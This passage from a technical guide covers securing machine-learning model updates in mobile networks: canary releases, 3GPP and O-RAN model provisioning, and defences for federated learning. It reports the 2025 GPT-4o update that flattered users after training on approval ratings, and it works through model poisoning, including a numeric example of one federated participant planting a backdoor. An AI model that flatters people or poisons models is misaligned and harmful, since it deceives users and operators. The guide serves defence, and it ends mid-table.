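Shadow running is the best stage for comparing accuracy, because both versions forecast the same 24,000 cell-hours a day. The shadow model must have its own output folder and no permission to send commands, or its forecasts might reach the equipment by mistake. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that two systems fed with the same traffic can influence each other, for example through a shared cache. Some operators may want to skip this stage, and 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, treats a similar trial in an emulated environment as optional.

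A shadow model's forecasts don't affect the network, but when a live model puts equipment to sleep, phones move to neighbouring cells and change the traffic that the model has to forecast next. Only a canary release can reveal problems caused by this feedback.

The control group has to match the canary. Google advises against comparing a service before and after a change, because a Monday release would compare working days with a weekend. *Best practices for configuring canary*, in the documentation for the release tool Spinnaker, recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version, started at the same time and given the same amount and type of traffic. The operator also needs separate figures for each group. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point.

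### Choosing a canary group that an attacker cannot predict

An attacker who knows which cells get the update first can train the model to behave well there. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, updates one of its main systems for free customers first, according to its 2026 account of its new release process. That order limits the harm from accidents, but an attacker could easily predict it.

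The operator could draw 60 cells at random as canaries. If an attacker had targeted 40 cells, the draw would include at least one of them 92% of the time. But a sleeping canary cell pushes phones into its neighbours, and if these belong to the control group, performance drops in both groups. The comparison is cleaner if the operator divides the network into 50 districts of 20 neighbouring cells and draws whole districts. However, 40 targeted cells around a stadium might fill just two districts. Three randomly drawn districts would include at least one of those two only 12% of the time, and ten districts 36% of the time.

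The operator can improve these odds by drawing separately from the districts that matter most. If six districts contain large venues and the second canary always includes three of them, it has an 80% chance of including a targeted district.

The operator makes the draw unpredictable by computing a keyed digest of each district's name together with the update's root digest, using a secret key that the supplier never sees. It then selects the districts with the lowest values in each group. The selection changes with every update, and an auditor who receives the key later can check that nobody picked convenient districts.

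### How many forecasts a canary needs

Call a forecast wrong if it misses the measured load by more than 30%, and suppose that version 49 is wrong 2% of the time. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing if version 50 is wrong 3% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two are equally good. The number of independent forecasts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,820

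The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With one forecast per cell per hour, 60 cells produce 1,440 forecasts a day and would reach 3,820 in less than three days.

Errors in neighbouring cells are often correlated, though. A concert or a thunderstorm affects a whole district, so twenty wrong forecasts in the same hour may have a single cause. If the errors within a district have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, to about 18,300. Reaching it would take nearly 13 days with 60 cells, or about four with 200. Even four days is optimistic, because errors in successive hours are also correlated.

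Backdoors are much harder to catch this way. If a trigger appears by chance once in a million inputs, a canary that processes 100,000 inputs meets it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The second canary makes 4,800 forecasts a day, so it would need three weeks to process even that many. A 95% chance of encountering the trigger requires about three million inputs, or 125 days of forecasts for the whole network. One wrong forecast among millions would not noticeably change the error rate, so someone would have to spot that individual forecast.

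### Faults that passed a staged release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

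OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had also used such ratings as a reward. A model trained to please users is likely to do well in a trial that measures how pleased they are. For the forecaster, the canary should be judged on figures that the supplier did not train on, such as blocked calls.

A fault can also be too rare to notice at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic normally releases changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live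 systems.

Several small faults can also hide one another. In spring 2026, three changes to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One change, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The company has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with soak periods in which the change runs for a while before spreading further.

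### What to monitor after the release

The operator can watch four kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Traffic counts differ from those in the training weeks | Many such changes do no harm |
| Output drift | The model finds spare equipment in 45% of cells instead of 30% | Holidays and seasons have the same effect |
| Disagreement with the old model | Version 49, now running in shadow, forecasts twice the load | Both versions may share a fault |
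| Effects on service | More blocked calls or slow connections | Customers have already noticed |

Input drift is easy to measure but causes many false alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on the inputs can detect changes that do not affect the model's performance.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose D3M, a method that monitors a model by measuring disagreement. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its answers. It measures how far these versions disagree with the main model on ordinary data, and repeats this many times to find the normal range. In live use, it raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the earlier values. At that setting, about 5% of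 checks raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is more than one a day with hourly checks.

D3M is meant for cases where the correct answer arrives late, such as predicting deaths in hospital. The forecaster's operator learns the actual load within an hour, so they can measure the error directly.

When the error rises, the operator has to find out whether people's habits have changed or someone is interfering. It can run the same recorded inputs through both versions and compare the traffic counters with the phone registrations that the test team uses as a second source:

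| Version 49 | Version 50 | Do the counters match the second source? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Wrong | Yes | A mistake or poisoning in version 50 |
| Accurate | Wrong | No | Someone may be using the counters to insert a trigger |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Real drift, or a fault that both versions share |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Broken or falsified counters |

Drift often develops gradually over many cells, while an attack may affect a few chosen ones. But a sudden change in a few cells is only a hint of an attack, because a new shopping centre can have the same effect.

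Automatic retraining should stop until someone has determined whether the performance counters were falsified. A 3GPP specification published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, describes monitoring a model's performance and retraining the model when its performance crosses a threshold. An attacker who falsifies the counters could trigger that retraining, and the system would then train the next model on the false figures.

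### Limits and fallbacks

Since tests and canaries can miss a backdoor, the operator should limit what the forecaster can do whatever it predicts. A small separate program can enforce rules such as these before any command reaches the equipment:

- Every cell keeps enough equipment on for basic coverage.
- Equipment that serves hospitals and emergency call centres never sleeps.
- At most a quarter of a district's capacity sleeps at the same time.
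- Sleeping equipment wakes as soon as the measured load passes 70% of the capacity still on.
- A missing, negative or outdated forecast counts as high load.

The program runs under its own account, and a model update cannot change the program's rules. According to 3GPP (2024), the functions of a network's management system include setting a model's permitted outputs and switching the model off.

An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows why the last rule matters. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file that lists the model's input features goes out to its whole network every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200. The newer version of the software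 crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. If a missing forecast became a zero in the same way, the operator would put busy equipment to sleep.

After the outage, Cloudflare changed its systems to keep using the last good file if they cannot read a new one. If there is no good file, the bot check lets traffic through without a score. The forecaster could similarly reuse its last good forecast for an hour, then switch to a fallback that involves no learning, such as the highest load measured in that cell at the same hour of the week over the past four weeks, plus 30%. If the counters may be wrong, all the equipment stays on. This uses more electricity, but customers keep their service.

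### Going back without accepting old versions

During the canary stages, the operator can still return to version 49 despite the protection against rollback attacks, because the update metadata lists both version 49 and version 50. Once the supplier removes version 49 from the list, the servers reject it.

The solution is to reissue the old weights as a new version. If version 51 already exists, the supplier copies the files of version 49, changes the version number in the configuration to 52, and signs a new manifest. The servers accept it because 52 is higher than 50 and 51. The weights keep their old digest, so the operator can quickly confirm that only the version number has changed. The test team then signs a pass for the new root digest. The original provenance record still describes how the weights were produced.

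The supplier can prepare such a package with every release and keep it out of the metadata until someone needs it. It should not reissue a version it withdrew for a security flaw, because the higher number would make the flawed model a valid entry on the list. In that case, the operator keeps using the fallback.

### A withdrawal hour by hour

Suppose version 50 went into full release on Monday and underestimates the load around an arena on concert evenings. Nobody tested it for concerts, and none took place during the canary. By Saturday, version 51, which the supplier trained from version 50, controls 200 cells in its second canary.

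| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 19:10 | The limit program wakes equipment in 31 cells near the arena, and the duty engineer receives an alarm |
| 19:15 | **Stop:** the engineer switches all 1,000 cells to the fallback, halts the release of version 51 and pauses retraining |
| 19:30 | **Preserve evidence:** the security team copies the servers' memory, model files, recent inputs and logs before anyone restarts a server |
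| 20:00 | A replay of the evening's inputs shows that version 49 is accurate and versions 50 and 51 are wrong |
| 20:30 | **Revoke:** two members of the security team add both faulty root digests to the admission policy's list of refused models |
| 21:30 | **Revert:** the supplier signs metadata that lists version 52 and removes versions 50 and 51 |
| 22:00 | Version 52 takes over 60 cells, then the whole network at 23:00 |
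| Sunday | **Find affected sites:** the operator searches its records for every server that loaded either version and for every model derived from them |

Switching to the fallback needs no new signature, so one engineer can do it within minutes and the supplier has time to find its key holders. OpenAI also began with a quick measure, changing GPT-4o's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

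The engineer should also withdraw an update without waiting for a diagnosis. In the November outage, some of Cloudflare's machines produced good files and others bad ones, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. Its status page also went down, and staff at first suspected an attack. Errors began before 11:30, but Cloudflare didn't stop distributing the files until 14:24. By 14:30 it had sent an older file to the whole network, and most services recovered.

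Revoking the digests is enough if the training data was at fault. If someone may have stolen the signing key, the supplier should revoke the key as well, and will then have to sign version 52 with a new one.

The operator finds the affected sites by combining the loader's logs with reports from the small servers beside the transmitters. It then uses the parent digests in the provenance records to find compressed copies and later models derived from the faulty one. Some sites may be offline, so the incident stays open until every affected site has reported that it no longer runs a faulty version. The operator also needs to know which equipment went into sleep mode because of the bad forecasts. 3GPP (2024) lists tracking a model's decisions and their context as a use case for network management.

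The security team computes a digest of each piece of evidence, signs the list of digests, and stores everything where the people handling the incident cannot change it. The team should agree in advance who may read the recorded inputs. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted its engineers' access to users' conversations, which protected the users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

Zero-trust controls can hinder engineers during an incident. Cloudflare protects its systems with its own security products, so an outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to end it. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. The forecaster's operator should make sure that an engineer can switch to the fallback even when the identity service is down, and that the switch is recorded.

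### When an urgent fix may skip stages

InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's global outages in late 2025 followed near-instant changes intended to improve security or bot detection, which spread faulty settings across hundreds of data centres. The company now releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. Gradual release need not be slow; in one week of 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 staged releases of a single system.

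A good fallback makes most fixes less urgent, because the operator can switch off the faulty model and test its replacement properly. If the fallback is also inadequate, the operator can replace the two-day shadow run with an hour of replaying recorded traffic, shorten the first canary to four hours and skip the second. Roughly 44 independent forecasts per group are enough, by the earlier formula, to detect a jump in the error rate from 2% to 20%. Correcting for neighbouring cells raises this to about 210, which 60 cells produce in three and a half hours. The short canary would catch a badly broken model but not a rise in the error rate to 3%.

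Some steps should stay even in an emergency. The loader still checks the signature, files and formats, because an attacker may have invented the emergency to get a model through. The test team still runs the cases where errors would be most damaging, and the limits on the model's actions remain in force. The operator also needs a fallback and a canary run of at least a few hours. Two people approve the shortened release, with an expiry date, and the operator completes the skipped stages while the fix is running. If it has not completed them by that date, it returns the cells to the fallback.

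## Updating analytics models in the 5G core network

The operator set up the cell forecaster's servers itself, so it could choose how updates reach them. It has less freedom in the 5G core, the part of the network that registers phones, sets up their connections and routes their data. There, 3GPP's specifications define how a model gets from the software that trains it to the software that uses it, and the operator has to fit its own checks around that procedure.

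### The functions that handle a model

The core consists of network functions that offer services to one another. Five functions or parts of functions are involved in a model update:

| Name | Job |
|---|---|
| NWDAF, the network data analytics function | Collects data about the network and gives other functions statistics and predictions |
| MTLF, the training part of an NWDAF | Trains models and supplies them |
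| AnLF, the inference part of an NWDAF | Runs models to produce the statistics and predictions |
| ADRF, the analytics data repository function | Stores data and trained models |
| NRF, the network repository function | Keeps a register of all functions and issues access tokens |

The MTLF produces a model, the ADRF distributes it, and the AnLF uses it. The NRF does not store models, despite having "repository" in its name. 3GPP calls the MTLF and AnLF logical functions, and one NWDAF can contain either or both.

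Suppose the operator uses a model to predict, an hour ahead, the load on the functions that set up data sessions, and starts extra copies of those functions when the prediction is high. A model that underestimates the evening peak would leave phones unable to connect across a whole region, not just in a few cells.

### One update from training to use

3GPP publishes its specifications in numbered releases. In Release 18, 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* describes how an AnLF gets its models. For the load model, an update would work like this:

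1. The AnLF finds a suitable MTLF in its own settings or through the NRF, which also issues it an access token.
2. The AnLF subscribes to models for an analytics ID, the standard label for a type of prediction. It can limit the request to an area, a period or a group of phones, and state the accuracy it wants.
3. The MTLF decides whether an existing model will do. If not, it collects data from other functions, the ADRF or the network's management system, and trains the model further.
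4. The MTLF sends a notification with the address of the model file. It can add the period and area in which the model is valid.
5. The AnLF fetches the file and uses the model.
6. When the MTLF has retrained the model, it sends another notification.

The AnLF can also ask for a model once, without subscribing.

Accuracy feedback can use the same subscription. The AnLF compares each prediction with the load measured an hour later. If the errors grow, it can change its subscription to ask for better accuracy, and the MTLF may respond with a different or retrained model. As with the cell forecaster, falsified measurements could trigger retraining, so the operator needs a way to pause this loop.

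The notification contains an address but no digest, so someone who controls the storage could replace the file before the AnLF fetches it, and the AnLF would have nothing to compare it with. The validity period and area indicate only when and where a model applies, and cannot be used to tell whether the file is genuine or the newest version.

The procedure also has no step for the operator to approve the model. If the AnLF loads each new file as soon as the notification arrives, a poisoned update can go live within seconds of training. The operator should require the AnLF's loader to keep using the old model until the new one has passed the admission policy and the test team has signed its test result.

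### Why the repository is not fully trusted

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023) identifies weaknesses in how the core stores and shares models. One is that models are exposed in the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF), which the study does not consider fully trustworthy. An intruder in the ADRF could copy the models or pass them on.

Access tokens are also too coarse. They normally permit a whole service or operation, such as retrieving models. A function that needs the load model could use the same token to fetch a fraud-detection model, and the ADRF could not detect the misuse.

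All the threats listed in the study involve someone reading or copying a model without permission, because vendors regard their models as trade secrets. The study does not list the threat of someone replacing a stored model with a harmful one. This is the greater danger to the operator, because a harmful load model can disconnect customers, whereas theft mainly costs the vendor money.

Companies proposed nine solutions:

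| Solution | Who decides on access | Protection in the ADRF | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The NRF, by type or identity of the function | None | Cannot distinguish one model from another |
| 2 | The MTLF, which gives the AnLF a credential for the ADRF | Keys for encryption and for detecting changes | Leaves out how to renew or revoke keys |
| 3 | The NRF, with a token that names the model | None | An intruder in the ADRF can read the model |
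| 4 | The NRF, which lets the AnLF ask the MTLF for keys | Keys for encryption and for detecting changes, with an expiry time | A proxy between the functions may be able to read the keys |
| 7 | The NRF and the MTLF, with a token that names the model | Encryption, with the key locked to the AnLF's public key | Needs extra processing and many messages |
| 10 | The NRF and the MTLF, by vendor; the ADRF then issues an address that works once | Left to the vendor | Depends on knowing the true vendor of the AnLF |
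| 11 and 12 | The NRF, by vendor and analytics ID | Left to the vendor; in 12 the model stays in the MTLF | The same |
| 13 | The MTLF, which sends the ADRF a list of permitted functions | Left to the vendor | The same |

Only solutions 2 and 4 describe a key for detecting changes, and in both the MTLF shares this secret key with every AnLF that receives the model. An intruder who took over one AnLF and the ADRF could therefore alter the model and compute a valid check value, and the other AnLFs would accept the altered model. An OMS signature would prevent this because the AnLFs would not hold the signing key. The vendor could add the signature without changing the 3GPP procedure.

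The study's conclusion combines several of the solutions. The NRF issues a token only if the AnLF's vendor may receive models for the requested analytics ID. The MTLF then decides which of those models the AnLF may have, and the ADRF enforces that decision. The ADRF stores models encrypted unless it and the MTLF form a single system, come from the same vendor and are in the same security domain of the operator.

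This exception fits poorly with zero trust because an intruder who breaks into that domain can read every model in it. The conclusion also leaves it to the operator and its vendors to agree on how far the MTLF, ADRF and AnLF should trust one another.

The vendor check in Solutions 10 to 13 depends on the NRF being able to verify which vendor made an AnLF, but the study leaves open how the NRF would do this. If a function can enter any vendor's name when it registers, an intruder can enter a permitted one and pass the check.

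### What the security specification requires

Unlike a study, 3GPP's main security specification for 5G, *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* (TS 33.501), is binding. Its Release 18 version requires every network function to support TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, with certificates on both sides. Functions inside one operator's network must use TLS unless the operator protects the network by other means. They must also get a token from the NRF before they request analytics or supply data for them.

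To add rules for models, several companies drafted a change to the specification, 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023). It turns the study's conclusion into a procedure with two tokens:

1. The MTLF registers with the NRF and lists the vendors that may receive its models for each analytics ID.
2. The AnLF gets a first token and asks the MTLF for a model.
3. The MTLF checks the token, chooses a model and adds the AnLF to the ADRF's list of permitted functions for that model.
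4. The AnLF gets a second token, for the ADRF.
5. The ADRF checks the token and the list, then provides the file's address.
6. The AnLF fetches the file and decrypts it.

If the MTLF supplies no list, only the MTLF can retrieve the model, which is a sensible default. But the draft leaves the encryption method to each vendor and does not specify how the AnLF gets the key, so two products could both follow the procedure and still be unable to exchange a model.

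The draft dates from August 2023 and leaves several questions open, so an operator should not treat it as a list of current requirements. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026, version 19.5.0) is a better basis for a contract. The contract should still specify the encryption method, how keys reach the AnLF, and the signature the vendor must supply.

According to 3GPP, the core's token system also does not cover notifications. During model provisioning, a notification gives the AnLF the address of its next model, so another function with a valid certificate might be able to send a false address. The AnLF should accept a notification only if the sender's certificate belongs to the MTLF it subscribed to and the message matches an open subscription.

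### Models from other vendors

Release 18 lets an analytics function (AnLF) use models from another vendor's training function (MTLF), but only if the MTLF lists the AnLF's vendor. The functions also need a common file format and software that can run the model. 3GPP leaves these details to agreements between vendors and does not standardise the field that describes them. An operator that buys the two functions from different vendors should ask both to demonstrate a complete update before it signs a contract.

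The same release does not allow one MTLF to supply a finished model to another, but MTLFs can train a model together through federated learning, which has its own permissions. Release 19 extends this cooperation. Its preparatory study, as quoted by 3GPP, defines horizontal federated learning, where participants hold the same kinds of data about different phones, and vertical federated learning, where they typically hold different data about the same phones.

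An operator with older equipment also has to confirm what that equipment can enforce. An NWDAF often obtains data through the DCCF, a function that coordinates data collection. A current NRF checks that both the NWDAF and the DCCF are authorized to receive the data, but 3GPP notes that an NRF from Release 16 or earlier does not check the DCCF. In that case, the function that supplies the data has to check the DCCF's authorization.

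### Connection, permission and soundness

A secure connection, permission to fetch a model and a sound model are separate matters, and the 3GPP procedures cover them unevenly:

| Question | What the 3GPP procedures provide | What is left to the operator and its vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider read or change messages between two functions? | TLS with certificates on both sides | Protection against functions that pass data on |
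| May this AnLF fetch this model? | Tokens, and in the draft a list for each model | Proof of the AnLF's vendor |
| Are these the files that the MTLF finished? | Encryption in some cases, by a method the vendor chooses | A signature over every file, and a check when the AnLF loads them |
| Does the model behave well? | An accuracy target that the AnLF can request | Tests for poisoning, staged release, and limits on what the model can do |

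The first row needs more than TLS to protect training data. When the DCCF collects load figures for the MTLF, the tokens prove the requester's identity to the data source, but they do not prove to the MTLF that the figures are unchanged. Each TLS connection ends at the DCCF, so an intruder there could lower the figures before passing them on. If the source signs the figures, the MTLF can detect the change.

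An MTLF can follow every token and encryption rule and still supply a poisoned model. The operator therefore needs the same acceptance test as for the cell forecaster, with test cases for the core such as New Year's Eve, a mass reconnection after a power cut, and the failure of a neighbouring data centre. A separate program should also keep a minimum number of session functions running, whatever the model predicts.

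### Zero trust in later 3GPP work

A function can also become harmful after it has authenticated. 3GPP noted in the same study that a misconfigured or corrupted function should no longer be trusted just because it authenticated earlier. Two solutions would have the NWDAF check for warning signs, such as malformed messages, failed token checks or an unusual number of requests.

One of the two solutions assumes that the NWDAF is trustworthy. If an attacker has poisoned the detection model, the NWDAF could overlook the attacker's other activities. Neither solution comes with evidence about missed attacks or false alarms, and 3GPP did not turn either into binding rules.

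*AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025), an overview of 3GPP's AI services, describes splitting a model between a phone and a server because phones have limited battery and computing power. The two halves need matching updates. An attacker who delivered a new half to the server and an old half to the phone could break the model without altering either file, so a signed record should state which halves belong together.

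The draft study TR 33.786 (3GPP, 2025) covers a service layer that helps applications use AI. Like TR 33.738, it is mainly about who may take part in training a shared model and who may fetch a model. An authorised participant can still send something harmful, which matters most when several participants train one model.

### Federated learning and the averaging formula

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server. The server averages the changes, applies the result to the shared model and sends the new model back. Training can take dozens of these rounds. The operator might use this method to train the load model on data from ten regions without moving the data to one place.

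If participant k has n_k records and proposes the change Δ_k, the new weights are

w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

where n is the total number of records. A participant with twice as many records has twice the influence.

Under 3GPP's rules, the NRF authorises the server's NWDAF to recruit participants, based on the vendors that each participant accepts, whereas a participant's own authorisation is implicit. According to the 3GPP draft, this is because a participant can join only if the server selects it. This keeps out uninvited functions but does not restrict what an invited participant sends.

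A region can report a false number of records. If nine regions truthfully report 1,000 records each and the tenth claims 9,000, the tenth gets half the weight in the average. The server should cap the reported counts or compare them with the number of phones in each region.

### How one participant can replace the result

Assume that ten regions have equal influence and that one weight in the shared model is 2.00. Nine honest regions propose these changes:

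0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12

They add up to 0.90. The tenth region is under an attacker's control, and the attacker wants the weight to be 1.00. The average change must then be −1.00, so the ten changes must add up to −10.00. The attacker sends −10.90:

(0.90 − 10.90) / 10 = −1.00

The new weight is 1.00, the value the attacker wanted. By doing the same for every weight, the attacker can replace the whole model with one that contains a backdoor. The attacker does not need to know the other changes, because they are small late in training. An attacker who ignored them and sent −10.00 would still move the weight to 1.09, close to the target.

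### Clipping and robust averaging

Clipping limits the size of each participant's change. If C is the limit and ‖Δ‖ the overall length of a change across all weights, the server uses

Δ_clipped = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Robust averaging instead reduces the influence of extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each weight, or the mean of the two middle values when their number is even. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The rules give these results in the example:

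| Rule | Combined change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clipping at 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Median | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest value | 0.0975 | 2.0975 |

All three defences stop the sudden replacement, but an attacker can get around clipping by making small changes over many rounds. A change of −0.20 is within the limit and lowers the average by 0.02 each round, which adds up to −1.00 after 50 rounds. Updates from honest regions will push the weight back if the change makes their own predictions worse, but are unlikely to if the weight matters only when a trigger is present.

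A low limit also slows honest training. At 0.05, the server would shrink all nine honest changes in the example, and the model would learn about half as fast.

Robust averaging can discard patterns that occur in only one region. Suppose one of ten regions contains a large stadium and proposes a change of 0.80 to a weight that handles match evenings, and the other nine propose zero. The plain average is 0.08, but the median and the trimmed mean are both zero. The shared model would never learn about match evenings, and the stadium region's update would look like an attack.

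The operator also has to decide how many attackers to expect. If two of the ten regions each send −10.00 and the server discards only one value at each end, one false value remains and the combined change is about −1.2. Discarding two at each end removes both false values, but the server ignores four of the ten regions for each weight.

### Hiding updates and checking them

The changes that a participant sends can reveal something about its data, such as where people gather. Secure aggregation hides each participant's changes from the server. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts. If two regions propose 0.09 and 0.10 and agree on the number 7, they send 7.09 and −6.90. Each message alone looks meaningless, but the sum is still 0.19.

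The server then never receives the individual changes, so it can compute their average but not their median. This protects honest participants, but it also hides the attacking region's change of −10.90.

One compromise is for participants to attach cryptographic proofs that their hidden changes are within the clipping limit, although the proofs take extra computing time. Another is for the server to run its checks inside a trusted execution environment. Participants who trust the hardware's maker can then use remote attestation to confirm which program will read their changes.

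A simpler method is to hide changes only within small groups. If ten regions are split into five pairs, the server receives the sum of each pair's changes and takes the median of the five sums. One attacker can corrupt only one sum, and the other four still produce a reasonable result. But three attackers in different pairs would corrupt three of the five sums, whereas if all ten changes were visible, seven of the ten values would still be honest. A sum of two changes also reveals more about each region than a sum of ten.

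When ten regions belong to one operator, being able to inspect each region's change is probably worth more than keeping the changes secret between regions. The operator can require every region to sign its change, and can store the signed changes with the model's provenance record. If it later finds that one region sent false changes, it should return to the last model from before that region's first suspicious round. Subtracting the false changes is not enough, because the other regions started their own training from a model that already contained them.

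When competing operators or vendors train a model together, they may refuse to show their changes to anyone. The final model then needs especially thorough testing, and each participant should test it on its own hidden data before using it.

### A zero-trust study of vehicle devices

One attempt to combine zero trust with federated learning comes from another industry. Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, designed a system for devices that owners or workshops add to a vehicle after its sale. The system predicts faults, detects misuse of software updates and decides whether a device may receive an update. It has five stages:

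1. A program on each device collects measurements and evidence about the device's condition, such as the age of its last attestation.
2. The device or its vendor's gateway trains a local model.
3. Clipping, secure aggregation and random noise protect the resulting changes.
4. A validator scores each change before it enters the average.
5. A policy engine allows the device's update request, demands further checks or puts the device in quarantine.

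The validator scores each change from 0 to 1 based on its size and direction, its effect on a separate set of test data, the state of the device and the participant's earlier changes. It accepts changes that score above 0.62, rejects those below 0.45 and gives those in between less weight in the average. This middle category would help the stadium region, whose changes are unusual but legitimate.

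Puppala tested the system in a simulation with 12 vendors, 240 devices and 144,000 synthetic five-minute records. Without attackers, its F1 score for detecting intrusions was 0.897, compared with 0.856 for plain averaging. F1 combines the share of intrusions found with the share of alarms that are correct.

In the attack test, 20% of the participants in each round sent harmful changes and labelled intrusions as harmless. The system still found 84.2% of intrusions. The comparison with other methods is less certain, because the paper's text and its results table disagree:

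| Method | Intrusions found, according to the text | According to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| FedProx, which keeps local models close to the shared one | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.1% | Not listed |
| Puppala's system | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The new system is ahead in both versions, but its lead over plain averaging is either 23 or 15 percentage points.

The validator accepted 88.9% of the honest changes, but also 18.7% of the harmful ones. If 20% of the eight participants in each round are attackers, or 1.6 on average, the validator would fully accept about 24 harmful changes over 80 rounds. That may be tolerable if each change only slightly reduces overall accuracy, but it is more worrying if the attacker is planting a backdoor, which the study did not test.

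Puppala also does not explain how the design would resolve the conflict with secure aggregation. The coordinator rejects suspicious changes, which requires examining them individually, yet Puppala says secure aggregation keeps individual changes hidden.

Checking each update request took 44 milliseconds on average, twice as long as a simpler check based on certificates, but well within the simulation's limit of 100 milliseconds. The system wrongly quarantined 2.6% of normal requests. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 small servers would have about 26 of them wrongly blocked at every update.

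Puppala states that the results do not show how the system would perform in the field, and that a stronger attacker might imitate harmless changes in the data or compromise the attestation itself. The validator's thresholds were also set using the same synthetic data as the test. Before using such a system for the load model, the operator would have to set its own thresholds on real traffic and include the stadium region, a planted backdoor and an attacker who knows the rules in its tests.

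## Updating models and control applications in open radio networks

The radio network poses a difficulty beyond those of the 5G core, because outside companies can supply both the models and the programs that use them. Operators traditionally bought the radio network as a closed system from one vendor. An open radio network, or O-RAN, divides that system into parts with published interfaces, so an operator can combine several vendors' parts and install control programs from other companies. An update from a small software company can therefore determine which cell a phone uses.

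### Two controllers and their applications

In an open radio network, radio units send and receive the signals, while distributed and central units process them. The operator manages all of these through the Service Management and Orchestration layer (SMO). The SMO contains the slower of two controllers, the non-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The faster one, the near-real-time RIC, exchanges data and commands with the distributed and central units. Programs on the slower controller are called rApps, and those on the faster one xApps. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, give the time scales of the two control loops:

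| Controller | Applications | Time for one control loop | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC | rApps | More than 1 second | Which cells should take phones from a crowded neighbour this evening |
| Near-real-time RIC | xApps | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Whether to move this phone to another cell now |

An rApp can guide xApps by sending them policies. The cell forecaster would fit the rApp role, since it makes one forecast per cell per hour. A third kind of program, the dApp, would run inside the distributed and central units, but it had no official specification when Katsis and colleagues reviewed the field.

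An xApp can read the signal quality, speed and delay of individual phones. According to Katsis and colleagues, it can use this information to order a phone to move to another cell (a handover) or to change the list of neighbours to which a cell may send phones. It can also change the priority of a data connection or the capacity reserved for one group of users.

A model inside an xApp acts on live traffic without anyone checking each decision. An xApp that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so a faulty update can affect many phones before an engineer reads the first alarm.

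### The onboarding proposal

The security working group of the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body that writes the specifications, has proposed a process for admitting xApps. As Katsis and colleagues describe it, the process works like this:

1. The provider signs the xApp package and sends it to a trusted service, an outside organisation that the SMO already trusts.
2. The trusted service verifies the signature, tests whether the xApp behaves correctly, and checks that its files have the expected structure.
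3. The SMO signs the package and adds it to the catalogue of available applications.
4. The SMO reserves computing resources and deploys the xApp to the faster controller.
5. The xApp asks to register. The controller verifies the signatures of the provider and the trusted service, and checks that nobody has revoked their certificates.
6. The controller gives the xApp access to its services and informs the SMO.

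The second verification, in step 5, would catch a package that someone altered between the catalogue and the controller. It also lets the controller refuse an xApp whose provider lost its signing key after the SMO approved the package.

### Requirements and proposals

Katsis and colleagues write that the standards have not yet adopted these proposals. That is only partly true. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), which reproduces version 9.1 of the alliance's own text, makes several of the steps mandatory:

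| Step | Status in version 9.1 |
|---|---|
| The provider signs the package | Mandatory, for each file as well |
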